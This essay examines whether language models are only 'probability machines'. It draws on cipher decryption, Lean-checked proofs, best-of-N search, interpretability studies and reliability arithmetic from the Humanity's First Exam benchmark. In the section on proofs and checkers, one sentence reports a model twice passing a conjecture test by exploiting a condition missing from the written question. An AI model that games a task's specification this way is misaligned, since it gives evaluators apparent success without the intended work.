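The solved ciphers are compatible with the claim that errors follow the probability of text. A preference for ordinary sentences helps models find the key, as it helps human codebreakers, because a wrong key produces gibberish and the right one produces sensible French. The same preference turned "chanted" into "changed", and the solved ciphers don't show that it has gone. A historian would have good reason to worry that a model had replaced an odd word in the letter with a more probable one without marking the change.

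The way to deal with that worry is to do the last step without the model. Church published the table of symbols and a program that repeats the decryption, so anyone can confirm that each word follows from the table. He told Live Science that the solution is "mechanically testable" and that a wrong key would have almost no chance of producing a coherent message that also fits the historical facts.

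### Proofs, rewards and checkers

Mathematics provides a stronger test than ciphers, because a proof can be wrong at any step and still read well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among the achievements of 2026 AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised hypothesis includes the one Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has checked the work in both cases. The Riemann proof was checked by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved.

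A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century was not in the training text. Defenders of the phrase "probability machine" can reply in two ways.

Training by reward changes which text is probable. *Embers of autoregression* deliberately left training after pretraining out of its analysis. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that o1's abilities probably come from maximising reward as well as minimising prediction error. If a model is rewarded only for correct proofs, correct proofs become more probable outputs, just as post-training moves an assistant away from imitating writers and towards giving the best single response.

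This is true, but it changes the meaning of "likely". If likely text means text that is common in human writing, the claim that models can only repeat it is false. If it means whatever the model itself is likely to write, the claim is true of every possible model, even one that never makes a mistake, so it implies no limit on what models can do.

The other reply is that the proof checker deserves the credit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof on each independent attempt, and a checker rejects every invalid one. The chance of at least one valid proof in *n* attempts is

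1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The user sees only the proof that passed. The combination of model and checker is then extremely reliable, although any single answer from the model would almost certainly be wrong.

Much of the best work in mathematics uses an arrangement of this kind. Nature reports that in a 2026 test with ten problems, the best system, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, solved six by having ChatGPT's answers vetted or improved. The gain depends on the quality of the checking. A common method, best-of-N, generates several answers and keeps the one that a separate reward model scores highest. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found that this method improved results only to a limited extent, partly because of the reward model's weaknesses. Even Lean checks only that a proof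 establishes the statement Lean was given. In the August 2026 test on open conjectures, a model twice succeeded by exploiting a condition missing from the written question.

The reply about checkers is right about reliability, but it doesn't support the claim about limits. A checker can reject bad proofs but can't write a good one. If a program picked tokens blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing one particular proof of 1,000 tokens would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, and checking wouldn't help. There may be many valid proofs, but far too few to make up for such low odds. Search succeeds only because the model already gives valid proofs a high enough probability for search to find them.

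### From how a model works to what it can do

The form of a system's output doesn't determine how the system computes it. Imagine a device that, given "351 times 373 is", assigns a probability of 1 to each correct digit of 130,923 in turn, and does the same for every other multiplication. It outputs only next-token probabilities, and it never makes a mistake. Claims about language models' limits often rest on the argument that a model can't really calculate, plan or discover anything because it only predicts the next token, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

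A low-level description of a system is generally not enough to work out what the system can do. Human decisions depend on the activity of neurons, but nobody could tell from that fact alone whether people can learn algebra. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to study what its network has learned, or test it.

Small networks have provided some of the clearest evidence. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a tiny network trained on addition in which sums return to zero at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. With more training it got new ones right too, and the researchers found that it was treating the numbers as rotations around a circle and combining the angles. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal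 states. When they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning of rhymes is a similar case in a language model that people used.

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It argues that a language model stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, a model's text seems coherent because readers are used to text from people, who mean something by it, and so supply the meaning themselves.

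This is a better argument than the one from next-token prediction because it starts from the information the model receives in training. A model trained only on text can be skewed by what writers leave out, as with the colour of bananas. But text carries a lot of information about what it describes. The Othello network never saw a board, but it learned the board's layout from the moves alone. Developers have since added other sources of information. Training by reward gives a model feedback on whether its answer was right, and many models now process images and run code.

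The paper's point about readers has held up much better. A false date reads as fluently as a true one, and people do trust longer explanations more without good reason. The paper also raises the question of whether a model means anything by what it writes, which no test score can settle. Someone could accept the Riemann proof as correct and still deny that the model understood it. They would then have to admit that finding such a proof doesn't require this kind of understanding, so its absence is a poor guide to what models can't do.

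McCoy and colleagues also hold that low-level facts can help predict behaviour. They predicted GPT-4's odd failures from its training task before running the experiments. Their method works because it uses the model's training history, which the calculator example leaves out. It also accounts for new training. They expected o1 to be good at step-by-step tasks because its developers had rewarded reasoning, and to keep some preference for likely text because the developers had probably also trained it to predict text.

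### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times

A model can be able to do something and still not do it every time. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and someone relies on it for 100 independent tries. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model with a 1% chance of error per try has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 tries. The chance of finding a proof in 100 attempts is the same if each attempt has a 1% chance of success. To have a 99% chance of 100 right answers in a row, the model would need to be about 99.99% accurate per try. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, makes the same point about jobs with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a job that needs every step to be right is more likely to fail than succeed once it has 23 steps.

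This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. Two hypothetical models could both be right 99% of the time, but one has a 1% chance of getting any question wrong, while the other always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and the rest right.

| Chance of no errors in 100 tries | Random slips | Fixed blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| The same question every time | 37% | 99% |
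| A different question every time | 37% | 37% |

The model with fixed blind spots is far more dependable for someone who has one task and has already seen the model do it correctly. For someone with 100 unrelated questions, the two models are equally dependable. A majority vote over three tries would cut the other model's random errors from 1% to about 0.03%, but it would not fix the blind spots.

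Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures this kind of reliability on easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variations. A model passes a family only if it gets all four questions right on four attempts each, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

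The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right and passed 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The five leading models could solve every family at least once but passed only 85.8% on average, so their failures were almost entirely due to inconsistency.

GPT-6.2 Astra's figures also show that its errors were not independent. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, the model would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It passed far more because its errors were concentrated in a few of them. In this respect it is closer to the invented model with blind spots, except that it sometimes got even the difficult families right. Multiplying a single-try accuracy by itself therefore exaggerates the risk for someone who keeps asking similar questions.

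The exam isn't a fair sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if they thought a failure would look absurd. This excluded questions that all five models answered reliably, so the leading models are probably more dependable in ordinary use than their scores suggest. Human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, according to Faisal, even though the exam includes only questions that at least three of the four testers got right.

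Consistency also separates models on harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The models were fairly similar in how many questions they got right at least once, but the top scorers were much more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 questions, or 64%.

### What the description predicts

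If a model draws its answers from probabilities, it should sometimes answer the same question differently, and it does. The description also predicts what many mistakes will look like. They tend to be more ordinary than the truth, as when a model writes "changed" for "chanted" or replaces an obscure sentence with a famous quotation. When a model transcribes an old letter, the unusual spellings and surnames are therefore most worth checking, because an error there is likely to be a normal word. Similarly, a count of exactly 30 is more suspect than a count of 29.

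The description "probability machine" is much less useful for predicting how large the effect will be. In 2023 GPT-4 could decode almost no shift ciphers except the three most common ones, and anyone who took this as a limit on probability machines would have been badly wrong about models in 2026. The description also doesn't predict whether a model's confidence will be calibrated, since base models and assistants both compute probabilities but often differ in calibration. It doesn't explain when a model will guess instead of responding that it has no answer, which depends partly on how developers score the answers.

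The term "probability machine" is also little help with the kind of error that is now most common on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position in a picture. Extra reasoning improved these answers far less than it improved answers about text and symbols. The probability of a sentence may still play some part, for instance if a model favours common numbers when it counts mugs. But a model that misreads the colour of a letter in a neon sign has mainly failed to see it correctly, and no one would have predicted that from the statistics of English.
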